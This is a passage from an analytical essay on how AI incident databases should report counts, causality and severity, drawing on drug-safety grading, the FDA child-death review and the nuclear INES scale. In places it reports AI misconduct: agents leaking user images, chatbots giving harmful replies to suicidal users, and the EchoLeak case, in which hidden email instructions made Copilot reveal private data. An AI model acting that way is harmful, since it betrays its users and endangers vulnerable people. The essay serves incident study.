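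The total was reported more widely than these qualifications. A day later, Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* (2026) put the number in its headline and linked it in the summary to calls for government action. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, announced that incidents had gone "from a Trickle to a Flood". Neither headline mentions test runs. Parekh's also implies a trend, although there was no earlier total for comparison. The companies were investigating their models' behaviour more closely than before, so they would have found more incidents even if the models had not changed.

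The same investigations found 53 images from ChatGPT users that OpenAI's agents had leaked online, and a breach of an Australian government website, so the incidents should not be assumed harmless. These two findings are more informative than the total. A database should record each as an incident, and list the total as an aggregate claim with the note "number of runs not published".

Journalists also turn rates into counts. Heise's *ChatGPT*, a report on OpenAI's mental-health figures, opens with the claim that "millions of people" talk to ChatGPT about suicidal plans each week. Even with 850 million weekly users, 0.15% is about 1.3 million. There is good reason to print both figures, because the percentage sounds negligible on its own and the count sounds like an epidemic.

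### When no denominator is honest

Sometimes a number is available but does not measure the opportunity for harm. For example, dividing the number of victims of deepfake investment scams by the roughly 249 million American adults who are online would show nearly the same trend as the raw count, because the online population has barely changed since 2023. A more useful denominator would be the number of scam attempts, including those that people ignored, but nobody records it. Mengesha and colleagues decline to classify the trend in these scams, although they suspect that exposure is growing faster than harm.

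They also decline to give a rate for AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms. Verizon, a telecoms company that compiles an annual survey of data breaches, recorded 117 breaches at large financial organisations in one year and 50 in the next. This drop may not reflect a real improvement, because breaches in the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300 over the same two years, and in most cases Verizon did not know how large the victim was. The number of large financial firms in the world is easier to estimate, at perhaps 1,500 to 2,500, but it doesn't show how often they are attacked.

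Wrongful arrests after a false facial-recognition match also lack a reliable denominator. Campaigners have documented about two American cases a year, and seven federal agencies ran about 60,000 searches over roughly five years. Dividing the arrests by the searches would give a reassuring but unreliable rate. State and local police make most such searches and nobody keeps an inventory of them, while the documented arrests are only those that reached a court or the press.

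A general denominator for all AI would cover every entry in a database. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) plots a ratio of incidents to usage for frontier AI, using an index of each, and tests how the ratio changes when one or two components are left out. The ratio could give insurers a rough sense of the trend, but it can't show how likely any particular use is to go wrong, because a mile in a robotaxi and a conversation about suicide have no common unit of exposure.

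Dividing a database's own count by a good exposure estimate can be the worst choice. Six recorded cases among 12 million relevant conversations is a rate of one in two million, yet the estimate for those same conversations includes 4 million harmful responses. The six cases are people who came to public attention, usually after something terrible had happened, while the 4 million are replies that a clinician might have marked as bad. Even if both counts covered the same kind of event, the division would give the rate at which the database records harm, which may be a tiny fraction of the rate at which harm happens. An editor who publishes such a figure should call it "recorded incidents per million conversations" and never "risk".

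### What to print beside a count

The exposure should appear next to the count, at a similar size, because people who copy a number seldom follow a link to the methodology. For chatbots and self-harm, the panel might read:

| Item | Entry for 2025 |
|---|---|
| Recorded | 6 individual cases in the AI Incident Database |
| Question | Among American conversations seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, how many drew a harmful response? |
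| Estimated exposure | About 12 million conversations, up from 4 million in 2024 |
| Estimated harm | About 4 million harmful responses, up from 2.4 million |
| Estimated rate | About 33%, down from 60% |
| Evidence | Tier 2: combined partial sources, mostly from one company |
| Weakest assumption | Tests on deliberately hard conversations stand in for ordinary ones |
| Within the year | Harmful responses probably fell sharply after July |
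| Missing data | Figures from Google and the companion apps, and separate figures for teenagers |

If a benchmark exists, as with human drivers, the panel should name it and list what it leaves out. Chatbots have no equivalent yet. A 33% rate of bad responses would be easier to interpret if someone had measured how often friends, search engines or helplines respond badly to the same people.

If nobody can estimate the exposure, the panel should show "exposure unknown" and the name of whoever holds the missing figure. Leaving it blank is worse, because some readers will read it as zero and others will divide by whatever number they can find.

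Mengesha and colleagues told the professionals they surveyed that a single question takes one to two hours to evaluate, and about 80% of the 44 respondents said they would have time to do it themselves. At that rate, a small editorial team could maintain panels for its twenty most-quoted counts with about a week's work a year. It could leave the others marked "exposure unknown" until someone publishes the data.

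## Grading how likely it is that AI caused the harm

Readers can use a good denominator to judge how common a harm is, but not whether AI caused it in a particular case. Drug regulators face the same problem when a patient falls ill after taking a medicine, and they have several methods for judging single cases.

### How medicine judges a single case

One widely used set of categories comes from the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which manages the WHO's collection of suspected drug reactions. FDA staff reproduced the categories in a 2025 review of child deaths, which US Senator Johnson (2026) later released.

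| Category | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| Certain | The timing fits, no disease or other drug can explain the event, and it responds as expected when the patient stops the drug and, if necessary, restarts it |
| Probable | The timing is reasonable and another explanation is unlikely |
| Possible | The timing is reasonable, but a disease or another drug could also explain the event |
| Unlikely | The timing makes a link improbable, and there are other plausible explanations |
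| Conditional | Assessors need more data or are still examining it |
| Unassessable | The information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can add to it |

These categories leave the assessor to judge many things, such as what counts as reasonable timing. The Naranjo score, which researchers in Toronto published in 1981, breaks the judgement into ten questions whose answers add or subtract points. A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". The table shows the scoring for an invented patient who gets headaches after switching to New Zealand's reformulated thyroxine tablets.

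| Question | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Have earlier reports conclusively linked the drug to this reaction? | No | 0 |
| Did the headaches start after the patient took the drug? | Yes | +2 |
| Did they improve when the patient stopped? | Yes | +1 |
| Did they return when the patient restarted? | Yes | +2 |
| Could something else have caused them? | Yes | −1 |
| Did they return when the patient took a placebo? | Not tried | 0 |
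| Did a test find a toxic level of the drug? | Not tested | 0 |
| Did they change with the dose? | Not tried | 0 |
| Has the patient reacted to a similar drug before? | No | 0 |
| Does objective evidence confirm the reaction? | No | 0 |
| **Total** | **Possible** | **4** |

If the assessor decided that nothing else could explain the headaches, that answer would score +2 instead of −1, raising the total to 7 and making the case "probable". Only the placebo question tests whether expectation caused the improvement and the relapse, and nobody had tried a placebo.

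The score works badly for deaths, because nobody can stop the drug, restart it, change the dose or try a placebo after the patient has died. Without points from the four questions about those steps, the highest possible total is 8, so a death can hardly ever be rated "definite".

The WHO has a separate scheme for events after vaccination. Assessors ask whether there is strong evidence of another cause, whether research has already linked the vaccine to this kind of event, and whether there is strong evidence against a link. They then classify the event as consistent with a causal association, indeterminate, coincidental or unclassifiable. They subdivide "consistent" events by whether the cause was the vaccine itself, a defective batch, a mistake in giving the vaccine or the patient's anxiety about the injection. An AI database could separate causes in the same way, since a model's normal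 behaviour, a software fault and an operator's mistake need different remedies. But many AI harms are new, and the first cases of a new harm tend to be classified as indeterminate because the scheme relies on earlier research.

Structured questions seem to make assessors more consistent. When the Toronto team had six doctors and pharmacists judge 63 suspected drug reactions using ordinary categories, pairs of them agreed on 38% to 63% of cases. When they used the score, pairs agreed on 83% to 92% of the same cases. But people who follow the same rules can also make the same mistakes. The FDA staff concluded that no method had proved reliable and reproducible, and noted that experts who disagree about an alternative explanation can put the same case in very different categories.

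### The FDA's review of 96 child deaths

In *Deaths in children due to COVID-19 vaccines and CBER's path forward*, Prasad (2025) told staff at the FDA's vaccine centre, which he then led, that at least ten children had died "after and because of" Covid vaccination. The staff had examined 96 deaths reported to VAERS, and he counted every death they had graded possible or higher. He argued that the true number was higher because many deaths go unreported and the staff had cleared the vaccine in ambiguous cases.

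A week later, in a memo dated 5 December 2025, the staff graded no deaths as certain, two as probable, five as possible, 62 as unlikely and 27 as unassessable. All seven deaths graded probable or possible involved the heart, and all seven children had been autopsied. Five had myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle that was already a known side effect of these vaccines.

One of the cases graded "possible" was a 16-year-old boy whose family found him dead in bed four days after his second dose. The autopsy report attributed his death to the vaccine. CDC pathologists found myocarditis and traces of parvovirus, which can cause myocarditis but also turns up in healthy hearts. He also had an unusual coronary artery of a kind that doctors have linked to sudden death. The pathologists who first examined him replied in a medical journal that the damage did not look viral and that the parvovirus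 was incidental. "Possible" seems a fair grade here, but it does not mean that the vaccine killed him.

The FDA staff had warned that lay readers might take "possible" to mean "related". Prasad deliberately grouped the two. He had some precedent, since drug companies often treat possible reactions as related when deciding what to report to regulators. That threshold is sensible for reporting a suspicion, but it does not justify the phrase "because of". House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2025) made this objection, pointing out that Prasad's next sentence conceded that some of the links were only possible.

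At least one news report understated the grades. BioSpace's *FDA's own report shows no child deaths definitively caused by COVID vaccination* (2026) has an accurate headline, but the article reports that no deaths were "directly linked" to the vaccines. It also counts two probable deaths in addition to seven possible ones, when the seven already included the two. *COVID Coverup*, an opinion article in The Highland County Press, overstates the grades as Prasad did, saying the staff determined that several adolescents "had apparently died from" the vaccines.

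The newsletter Inside Medicine estimated that the real number might be zero but was probably between two and five. That guess is reasonable, but nobody can calculate the number from the grades, because the categories do not correspond to percentages. Jake Scott, the physician who criticised the government's plans for VAERS, argues in CIDRAP's *Manufacturing a scandal* that the review does not support Prasad's memo, though he accepts that fatal myocarditis does occur in rare cases after these vaccines.

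Prasad had not invented the figure of ten. In a second letter, Johnson (2026) published an email showing that the staff had first graded ten deaths probable or possible, then moved three of them to unlikely or unassessable by 5 December. The final memo still contains figures that appear to come from earlier drafts:

| Part of the memo | Probable | Possible | Unlikely | Unassessable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
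| Heading of the first case appendix | 2 | 8 | not given | not given |
| Table of contents | 2 | 6 | 62 | 26 |
| Results | 2 | 5 | 62 | 27 |

Hoeg (2026), in *New Information Disclosed*, asks whether internal pressure led to the changes. Tracy Beth Høeg, a former FDA official, had warned about these deaths before the review began. She objects to the removal of two cases, a girl with severe myocarditis and a 15-year-old boy with myocarditis who drowned six days after vaccination. She also wants independent reviewers to see the cases, with identifying details removed. The reviewers may have had good reasons for all three changes, since revising judgments is a normal part of such work. But Johnson, who had obtained the drafts, still did not know in June 2026 what had prompted the changes. A dated note explaining each change would have answered much of this suspicion, or given critics something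 specific to dispute.

The staff did not need certainty to recommend action. They considered the five deaths involving myocarditis new safety information and recommended adding "myocarditis with fatal outcomes" to the vaccines' labels. Whether the right total was seven or ten mattered little for that decision.

### Involvement, contribution and responsibility

For each AI incident, an editor has to judge separately whether an AI system was involved, whether it contributed to the harm and who is responsible. If a speeding driver hits a robotaxi waiting at a red light, AI was certainly involved but probably didn't contribute to the harm. If a fraudster uses a cloned voice to steal a pensioner's savings, AI contributed, but most people would hold the fraudster chiefly responsible.

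*AI Hacking Incidents* grades only the evidence that AI was involved in an attack. An attack is rated "confirmed" if the AI provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that the attackers used AI and has evidence such as recovered prompts. It is rated "strong" if a credible security firm or agency infers AI use from traces such as code that looks machine-written. It is rated "suspected" if AI use is plausible but the evidence is thin, second-hand or based on the attacker's own claim.

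The site separately records how much of each attack the AI carried out. The AI acted on its own in 25 of the 289 attacks, acted semi-autonomously in 67, and assisted a human in the other 197. These records do not show whether an attack would have failed without AI. A high grade also does not mean that the attack did much harm. The site grades as confirmed both the fake video call that cost the engineering firm Arup about $25 million and an attempt to fool the password company LastPass with a clone of its chief executive's voice.

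The AI Incident Database expresses doubt through wording instead of grades. Atherton and McGregor give editors these rules for incident titles:

| What the sources establish | Wording |
|---|---|
| An allegation or a pending lawsuit | "Allegedly", "reportedly" or "purportedly" |
| A company admits the event but not wider wrongdoing | State the event as fact, but stay cautious about disputed causes and harm |
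| A court or regulator formally finds a violation | State the finding and, where useful, who made it |
| A settlement without an admission | Keep calling the wrongdoing alleged |
| People dispute whether AI made a video | Attribute the claim, as in "Reportedly Identified as AI-Generated" |

These rules are sound, and they keep a database from presenting a settlement as a confession. But readers cannot tell from "allegedly" which part of a claim is in doubt. If a title reads "Chatbot Allegedly Encouraged User's Suicide", the company might accept that the conversation took place but deny that the replies were encouraging, or it might deny only that they affected the user. The description should therefore give the undisputed facts before the allegation.

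The database has separate fields for the alleged developer and the alleged deployer (whoever chose or operated the system). Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to guess the developer from a product's popularity or style. An incident database should go no further than this on responsibility, and should record what courts and regulators have decided without issuing its own verdicts.

### The records needed to establish a cause

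News articles rarely contain enough detail to explain why an AI agent did something. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what investigators need. The most important item is the activity log, which includes the system's instructions, the user's prompts, any web pages or emails the agent read, its written reasoning and its actions. Investigators also need the exact version of the model and its settings, a record of recent changes, and details of the tools the agent could use, including any errors they returned.

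Their example is EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. Hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot reveal private data. Public documents establish this, but they don't show whether Copilot mistook the instructions for its user's request or recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. These two failures might need different remedies, and only the logs could help investigators tell which one occurred. Even with the logs, investigators would have to be careful, because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer.

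Investigators who have the same model version and inputs can also replay an incident many times, which is the closest equivalent to restarting a drug. If the model gives the same dangerous reply in 40 of 100 replays, the original reply was probably not a fluke or a forgery. But a replay cannot show how the reply affected the person who read it. Paeth and colleagues point out that causation depends on what would have happened without the system, which may be unknowable even when the records are complete.

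The company may also delete the records. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, and longer for detected violations of its rules, while some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for no storage. A family might take more than 30 days to discover that a relative had been confiding in a chatbot. Editors who learn of a serious case should therefore immediately ask the company to preserve the records, and note the date of the request.

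### Chatbots, suicide and coincidence

Suicide was one of the more common causes of death among the 96 children in the FDA review. The reviewers did not find this surprising, because suicidal thoughts and attempts are common among adolescents. Some suicides among chatbot users would be unsurprising for the same reason, although it is much easier to see how a conversation could contribute to a suicide than how a vaccine could.

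The WHO estimates that about 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or roughly 9 in every 100,000. If a billion people use chatbots and have the same risk as everyone else:

1,000,000,000 × 9/100,000 = 90,000 deaths a year

That is about 1,700 a week, even if chatbots have no effect on anyone. Users are not a random sample of people, so the true figure could be much higher or lower, but it would still be very large.

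Many of these people would never have mentioned suicide to a chatbot, so a conversation about it is stronger evidence, but only somewhat, because people who discuss suicide are already at higher risk. OpenAI reports that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, which would be 1.5 million people among a billion users. Suppose these are the same people all year and their risk is 50 times the average, which is an invented figure. About 6,750 of them would die by suicide in a year, or 130 a week, again without any effect from the chatbot.

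Even when the log contains a harmful reply, that reply may not have caused the death. If 8% of those 6,750 people had received one, 540 deaths a year would have followed a harmful reply, even if no reply had affected the outcome. A journalist could accurately describe one of these cases every day without establishing that chatbots cause suicide.

The calculation also doesn't show that chatbots cause no deaths. If they caused 900 a year, the total would rise from 90,000 to 90,900, and nobody would notice, because nobody knows the expected number to within 1%. A 2% error in the estimated number of users would by itself change the expected number by 1,800. Chatbots might also prevent some suicides by persuading people to seek help. If they prevented 900 deaths and caused 900 others, the total would not change, even though 900 people had died because of a chatbot.

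To find out whether chatbots raise the risk overall, researchers would have to compare similar groups, as they did with infants who had and had not received RotaShield. A company could make such a comparison possible by introducing a safer model to some users first, if researchers could link accounts to health records without compromising anyone's privacy.

In a single case, the best evidence is a sign that the conversation changed what the person did. For example, a user might write that they are going to call their sister, then not call after the chatbot says she would not understand. That is much more informative than their having used the chatbot on the day they died. A harmful reply is worth recording as a fault in its own right, whatever editors conclude about what caused the death.

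### A grade that shows its reasons

Each entry should have an involvement grade, for which the three levels in *AI Hacking Incidents* would serve well, and a separate causality grade for whether the system contributed to the harm. Neither should depend on how severe the harm was. The causality grades could be:

| Causality grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Established | Good records show what the system did, and no credible explanation of the harm leaves it out |
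| Probable | Good records show what the system did, and explanations that leave it out are less likely |
| Possible | The system could have contributed, but the harm may well have happened without it |
| Unlikely | The timing is wrong, or another explanation fits much better |
| Cannot be assessed | Essential records are missing or contradictory |
| Not yet assessed | Nobody has examined the evidence |

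The definition should appear beside the grade on the page and in every download, because "possible" on its own can be misread, as happened after the FDA review. Adding possible and probable cases together and reporting the total as "caused by AI" would repeat Prasad's mistake.

Two people should grade each serious case separately before discussing it. The FDA staff graded their cases as a group to reduce variation between reviewers, but readers of a consensus grade cannot see how close the decision was. The page should give the final grade and note any disagreement. It should also name the assessors, or at least give their roles, and disclose any ties they have to the company or the family.

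An invented entry about the death of an adult chatbot user might have this history:

| Date | Causality grade | Reason | Assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Cannot be assessed | A lawsuit quotes six messages, but the company holds the full log | Two editors |
| 19 June | Possible | The full log shows the chatbot discouraging the user from calling a relative, but the user had also lost their job that week | Two editors and a psychiatrist; one editor preferred "probable" |
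| 2 November | Probable | Messages to a friend show that the user had planned to call the relative and dropped the plan after the chatbot's reply | The same three |

The old rows stay on the page when the grade changes, so anyone who quoted "possible" in July can see the reason for the change without reconstructing the history from leftover numbers in a table of contents.

Grading at this level takes time, and a small team could not do it for thousands of entries. Editors could reserve it for deaths, serious injuries and widely quoted cases, and mark the rest "not yet assessed".

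### The risk of dismissing victims

A bereaved family may reasonably fear that a company's lawyers will present a grade of "possible" in court as if it meant "probably not". The company may also hold the only log that could raise the grade, and would then benefit from withholding it. Prasad similarly complained that ambiguity worked in the product's favour in the FDA review.

Raising weak grades out of sympathy would not help victims for long. Prasad's count of ten deaths fell to seven, and much of the argument since has been about his exaggeration rather than the two deaths that the vaccine probably caused. Inflated grades would also hurt the families with the best evidence, because "probable" would no longer mean much.

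To protect victims, the database should also always keep "cannot be assessed" separate from "unlikely", because AI may have caused the harm even when the records are too incomplete to show it. If a company holds the missing log, the entry should name the company and give the date editors asked for the log and the company's reply. A refusal is not evidence that AI caused the harm, but readers are entitled to know about it.

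Low-graded reports should also remain public and searchable. Ten separate "possible" cases with the same unusual feature may together suggest a real problem, even if no single case could be graded "probable". Families should be able to submit evidence and ask for a new assessment by a different assessor.

A lawyer can still quote a grade selectively. The page can at least state next to each grade that it is an editor's judgement of the public evidence and not a finding about liability, so that the opposing lawyer can quote that statement in response.

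## Rating severity so that entries can be compared

Because a causality grade does not show how bad a harm was, many databases use a separate severity score, often a single number from 1 to 5. But harms can be bad in several ways. OECD's *Name it to tame it* distinguishes harms by their type, how easy they are to measure, how widely they spread, whether they are reversible, and whether they happened or only could have.

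These two invented entries have the same score:

| | Entry A | Entry B |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A chatbot tells a user to double a medicine dose | A bank's AI fraud filter freezes accounts for a weekend |
| Kind of harm | Physical | Financial |
| Worst harm to one person | Permanent kidney damage | Two days without money |
| People harmed | 1 | 40,000 |
| Reversible? | No | Yes, the bank refunds all fees |
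| How bad it could have been | Death | A customer misses urgent medicine |
| **Single score** | **3 out of 5** | **3 out of 5** |

If a database gives a severity score of 3 both to an incident that gravely harmed one person and to one that slightly harmed thousands, an editor could defend both scores. But a doctor looking for permanent injuries would have to open every entry with a 3, and a journalist might report that the two incidents were equally serious.

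### Ten scores instead of one

The MIT *AI Incident Tracker* partly avoids this problem. A language model rates each incident from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic") on each of ten kinds of harm, including physical harm, financial loss, privacy infringement and damage to democratic norms. Mylius (2025) explains in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* that the model first identifies the harms, then rates them in a separate step without the articles' commentary, because that commentary had led to errors.

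Mylius, who developed the tool, rightly does not claim that a given level is equally bad across the ten kinds of harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, used a scale adapted partly from his. Its level 5 begins at a million deaths for physical harm and at $100 billion for financial loss. If these thresholds were equivalent, a life would be worth $100,000. Yet MIT's FutureTech research group reports that when several kinds of harm were possible, the experts had to choose the highest level among them. That rule only makes sense if the levels are roughly comparable.

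The numbers are also unsuitable for arithmetic. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), which analyses tracker data on 1,498 incidents, points out that the ratings put harms in order but do not establish that the steps between them are equal. Each incident has 30 ratings, because the tracker rates direct, indirect and inferred harm separately for each of the ten kinds. The ratings in this data run from 0 to 5, although MIT's public description starts at 1, so anyone who downloads the data needs to know whether 0 means "no harm" or "no information".

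### How often two experts agreed

In its June 2026 pilot, MIT asked two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research to rate ten incidents independently, using the same reports and instructions as the language model. Each reviewer rated the severity of ten kinds of harm per incident, for a total of 100 ratings. The two reviewers' agreement, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was 0.31.

Kappa compares the reviewers' disagreement with what chance would produce:

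**weighted kappa = 1 − (observed squared differences ÷ squared differences expected by chance)**

Kappa here compares the reviewers' squared rating differences with those expected by chance, meaning if each reviewer's ratings were shuffled at random among the items. Squaring makes large gaps count for more, so a one-point gap counts as 1 and a three-point gap as 9. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the level expected by chance. The reviewers' kappa was 0.31, so their squared differences were 69% as large as chance would produce. By the usual convention, this is only "fair" agreement.

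They may have agreed on far more than 31% of the ratings, because kappa discounts matches expected by chance. In an invented example, two reviewers each rate 90 of 100 items 0 and the other ten 2, but only four items get a 2 from both. The reviewers match on 88 items, yet kappa is only 0.33 because most of those matches are zeros that would be expected by chance. Real severity ratings may well follow this pattern, since few chatbot incidents damage the environment. The low kappa still matters because readers care about the few harms that aren't rated 0.

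The reviewers then discussed their disagreements and settled on consensus ratings, which MIT compared with those of eight language models. Without any changes to their instructions, several models had a kappa on severity above 0.31, most clearly Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 27B and Kimi K2.5.

MIT compared the models with the consensus but the reviewers with each other, so these results don't show that the models rate severity better than experts. Each reviewer's original ratings would probably also agree with the consensus better than 0.31, because both reviewers helped to write it. A fairer test would compare the models and some new reviewers with a consensus that neither group had influenced. MIT also ran each model three times on the same incidents, which tests repeatability but not accuracy, since a consistent model may just repeat the same mistake. On average across all five of the tracker's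 classification schemes, Claude Opus 4.6 gave consistent answers 94% of the time, and Haiku 4.5 only 69%.

The sample is very small, and its 100 ratings are not independent, because a reviewer who misunderstands one lawsuit may get several of its ratings wrong. MIT also chose the incidents to cover its seven risk categories, so they do not represent the whole database. The pilot suggests that two informed people can follow the same instructions and still rate severity quite differently. It can't show which kinds of harm are hardest to rate or which of two similar models is better, and another pair of reviewers might get a noticeably different kappa. MIT plans a larger study.

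Other evidence suggests that small differences in severity mean little. In earlier spot checks, Mylius found that roughly 20% of incidents might have a rating that differs from a human's by one or two points, more often for qualitative harms than for quantitative ones. Paeth and colleagues found that better definitions and examples reduce disagreement between annotators but do not remove it, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal experiences. It can also be hard to tell whether an intangible harm happened.

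### The nuclear event scale

The nuclear industry has used a public severity scale, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), since 1990. Experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed it after several accidents attracted worldwide coverage. In the IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009), each level has a name, and each step is meant to represent a roughly tenfold increase in severity.

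| Level | Name | Example or rule |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Major accident | Chernobyl, 1986 |
| 6 | Serious accident | |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | One death from radiation |
| 3 | Serious incident | Highest level for weakened safeguards alone |
| 2 | Incident | |
| 1 | Anomaly | Weakened safeguards only |
| 0 | Below scale | No safety significance |

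Officials rate each event in three areas: its effect on people and the environment, damage to the barriers that contain radiation, and loss of "defence in depth", the layers of safeguards that prevent an accident. They publish the highest of the three ratings. If safeguards fail but nothing else happens, the rating cannot exceed Level 3. This cap lets officials publicise a dangerous near miss without rating it as high as a fatal accident.

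For the larger accidents, the rating for people and the environment depends on how much radioactive material escapes, not on how much radiation people receive. The IAEA reasons that a good evacuation might keep doses low and make a huge accident look small. This is sensible, but it means an accident can be rated Level 7 without having killed many people, which few newspaper readers would guess.

### Fukushima's changing rating

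After the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 disabled cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, Japanese regulators first rated the accident at Level 4. They then rated the reactors individually and put most of them at Level 5, although the radiation from all of them was a collective hazard (Albright and Walrond, *Characterizing the Crisis at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station*). On 18 March, unit 4 had a separate rating of Level 3 (Dalton 2011, *Fukushima-Daiichi Events Provisionally Rated INES Level 5*). On 12 April, the regulators combined three units into one event and raised the rating to Level 7 (Dalton 2011, *Fukushima-Daiichi INES Rating Increased To Level 7*).

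Japan's announcement that it was raising Fukushima to level 7 increased fears abroad that the situation could get worse, according to *Was Fukushima Rated Correctly on INES?* (Merrifield, 2011). But *Japan raises nuclear crisis level to 7* (Physics Today, 2011) attributes the change to new data on how much radiation had escaped, not to any change at the plant. Part of the increase also came from combining the reactor units into one event. An AI database has the same problem when a scam with thousands of victims can be recorded as one entry or many.

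Critics also objected that Fukushima now had the same rating as Chernobyl, although it had released about a tenth as much radioactive material. The Christian Science Monitor's *How can Fukushima crisis be rated as severe as Chernobyl?* quotes risk consultant David Ropeik as saying of the scale that "it can't even categorize things that precisely". On a scale with tenfold steps, a tenfold difference should separate the two accidents by about one level, but there is no Level 8 for Chernobyl. Some critics argued that engineers had designed the scale for other engineers. The manual instead describes INES as mainly a tool for communicating with the media and the public, which makes the confusion more damaging to the scale.

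In the first days at Fukushima, nobody knew how much radioactive material had escaped or whether the fuel had melted, so the evidence was consistent with anything from Level 3 to Level 7. Drawing on that experience, the IAEA suggests in *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (2014) that officials announce "at least Level 3" in such a case, and "at least Level 5" once it is clear that a core has melted. When a rating changes, officials should explain whether the accident has developed, new information has arrived or analysts have refined their estimate. Frequent changes can still make the public think nobody understands the situation.

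The IAEA also warns against using ratings to compare plants, companies or countries. Serious events are too few for a meaningful comparison, and reporting practices for minor ones differ. Some operators had used INES ratings as performance indicators, which the IAEA says creates pressure to argue for lower ratings. AI companies would face the same pressure if customers or insurers began ranking them by severity score.

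### Scales built for AI

The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) proposes separate tiers for harm that has happened (incident, serious incident and disaster) and harm that has not (hazard and serious hazard), which keeps a frightening possibility from looking like a disaster. In the OECD's incident monitor, a language model fills in a severity field from three news articles, but the published methodology does not define the field's levels. The model fills in the field when the monitor adds the entry, so if an injured person dies a week later, the field may still describe an injury.

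*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes six severity levels with familiar events as anchors. The upper limit of each level, in deaths, is a product of successive Fibonacci numbers: 21, then 21 × 34, then 21 × 34 × 55, and so on. The table gives the limits before rounding.

| Level | Upper limit (deaths) | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | A bad multi-car crash, a $20 million theft |
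| 2 | 714 | A plane crash, a $500 million scam |
| 3 | 39,270 | The 9/11 attacks, Hurricane Katrina |
| 4 | 3.5 million | The Iraq War, Brexit |
| 5 | 503 million | The Second World War |
| 6 | 117 billion | A third world war |

The examples make the levels easy to understand, and the scale suits catastrophe planning. But it would put nearly every incident now in public databases at level 1, including both a single suicide and the $25 million fake-video-call fraud at Arup. It also requires judgements that many readers would reject, such as placing Brexit beside the Iraq War. The limit for level 6 exceeds the number of people alive, so the top level has no real ceiling.

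*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades what an AI agent does as a result of an attack, from L0 (nothing harmful) to L6 (a chain of completed, increasingly harmful actions). L1 means a control blocked the attempt, L2 that the agent did something reversible to its own user, and L3 that it did something irreversible. An action that affects anyone else reaches L4, and one that gives the agent or attacker more access reaches L5.

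These definitions are clear enough for software to apply, and L1 distinguishes a blocked attempt from no attempt. However, the scale ranks actions by how far they reach rather than by how much harm they do. Deleting the only copy of a user's doctoral thesis would rate lower (L3) than sending a harmless file to the wrong address (L4). An incident database could use the scale's distinctions between blocked, reversible and irreversible actions without treating their order as a ranking of harm.

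### What to show readers

A public database should replace the single score with a few separate fields. One should give the worst harm to any one person, using levels with concrete examples:

| Level | Health | Money | Rights, privacy or dignity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Evidence shows no injury | Evidence shows no loss | Evidence shows no violation |
| Minor | A bruise | Less than a week's income | A system skips a graduate's name at a ceremony |
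| Moderate | A broken wrist that heals | A week's to six months' income | A wrongful refusal of a benefit, soon corrected |
| Serious | Permanent disability | More than six months' income, or a home | Weeks in jail after a false facial-recognition match |
| Fatal | Death | Not used | Not used |
| Unknown | Evidence does not settle it | Evidence does not settle it | Evidence does not settle it |

These anchors are suggestions, and editors would need to test them on real cases. The page should state that levels in different columns are not equivalent. Measuring losses against income is better than using dollar amounts, because losing $5,000 may be an annoyance to one victim and a disaster to another. Editors often won't know the victim's income, though, and will have to mark the level "unknown". If they have only partial information, they can borrow the nuclear wording and write "moderate or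 worse".

Entries need separate fields for the number of people harmed, given as a range where necessary, and for whether the harm is reversible. A death is still rated "fatal" even if its causality grade is only "possible".

Potential harm also belongs in a separate field. Otherwise, editors must either score a near miss as trivial or exaggerate what happened. But an editor who imagines enough further failures could rate almost any AI failure as potentially catastrophic. A workable rule is to imagine the incident without whatever stopped the harm and keep every other fact the same. For the sepsis alert that might have harmed a dialysis patient, the entry would list the actual harm as "none" if the records confirm it, the potential harm as "serious or worse", and the clinician's intervention as what prevented the harm.

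Companies should be able to submit evidence about severity, but editors should set the rating. In the nuclear industry, operators often propose ratings and regulators approve them, but an incident database has no inspectors to check a company's proposal.

For a group of incidents, the page should show how many fall at each severity level, as MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* already does in its charts for each kind of harm. Averages are misleading even within one kind of harm. On a five-point scale, ten incidents rated 2 average 2.0, but so do seven rated 1, one rated 3 and two rated 5. Totals are misleading too, because five trivial incidents would equal one catastrophe.

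The chart must include the unknowns. Here is an invented distribution of health harms in 200 incidents:

| None | Minor | Moderate | Serious | Fatal | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | 25 | 20 | 5 | 40 |

At least 25 of the 200 incidents (12.5%) were serious or fatal. If all the incidents of unknown severity were also serious or fatal, the share would be 32.5%. Excluding them would give 15.6%, which looks more precise than the evidence allows. All three percentages describe recorded incidents, not all AI failures.

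## Showing change over time without mistaking attention for danger

A severity chart covers one period, and most readers will also want to know whether things are getting worse. The Loss of Control Observatory, which searches posts on X for misbehaving AI systems, has tried harder than most databases to answer that question. Its first study found a 4.9-fold rise in monthly incidents, and newspapers reported a further jump in July 2026.

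### How the Observatory finds incidents

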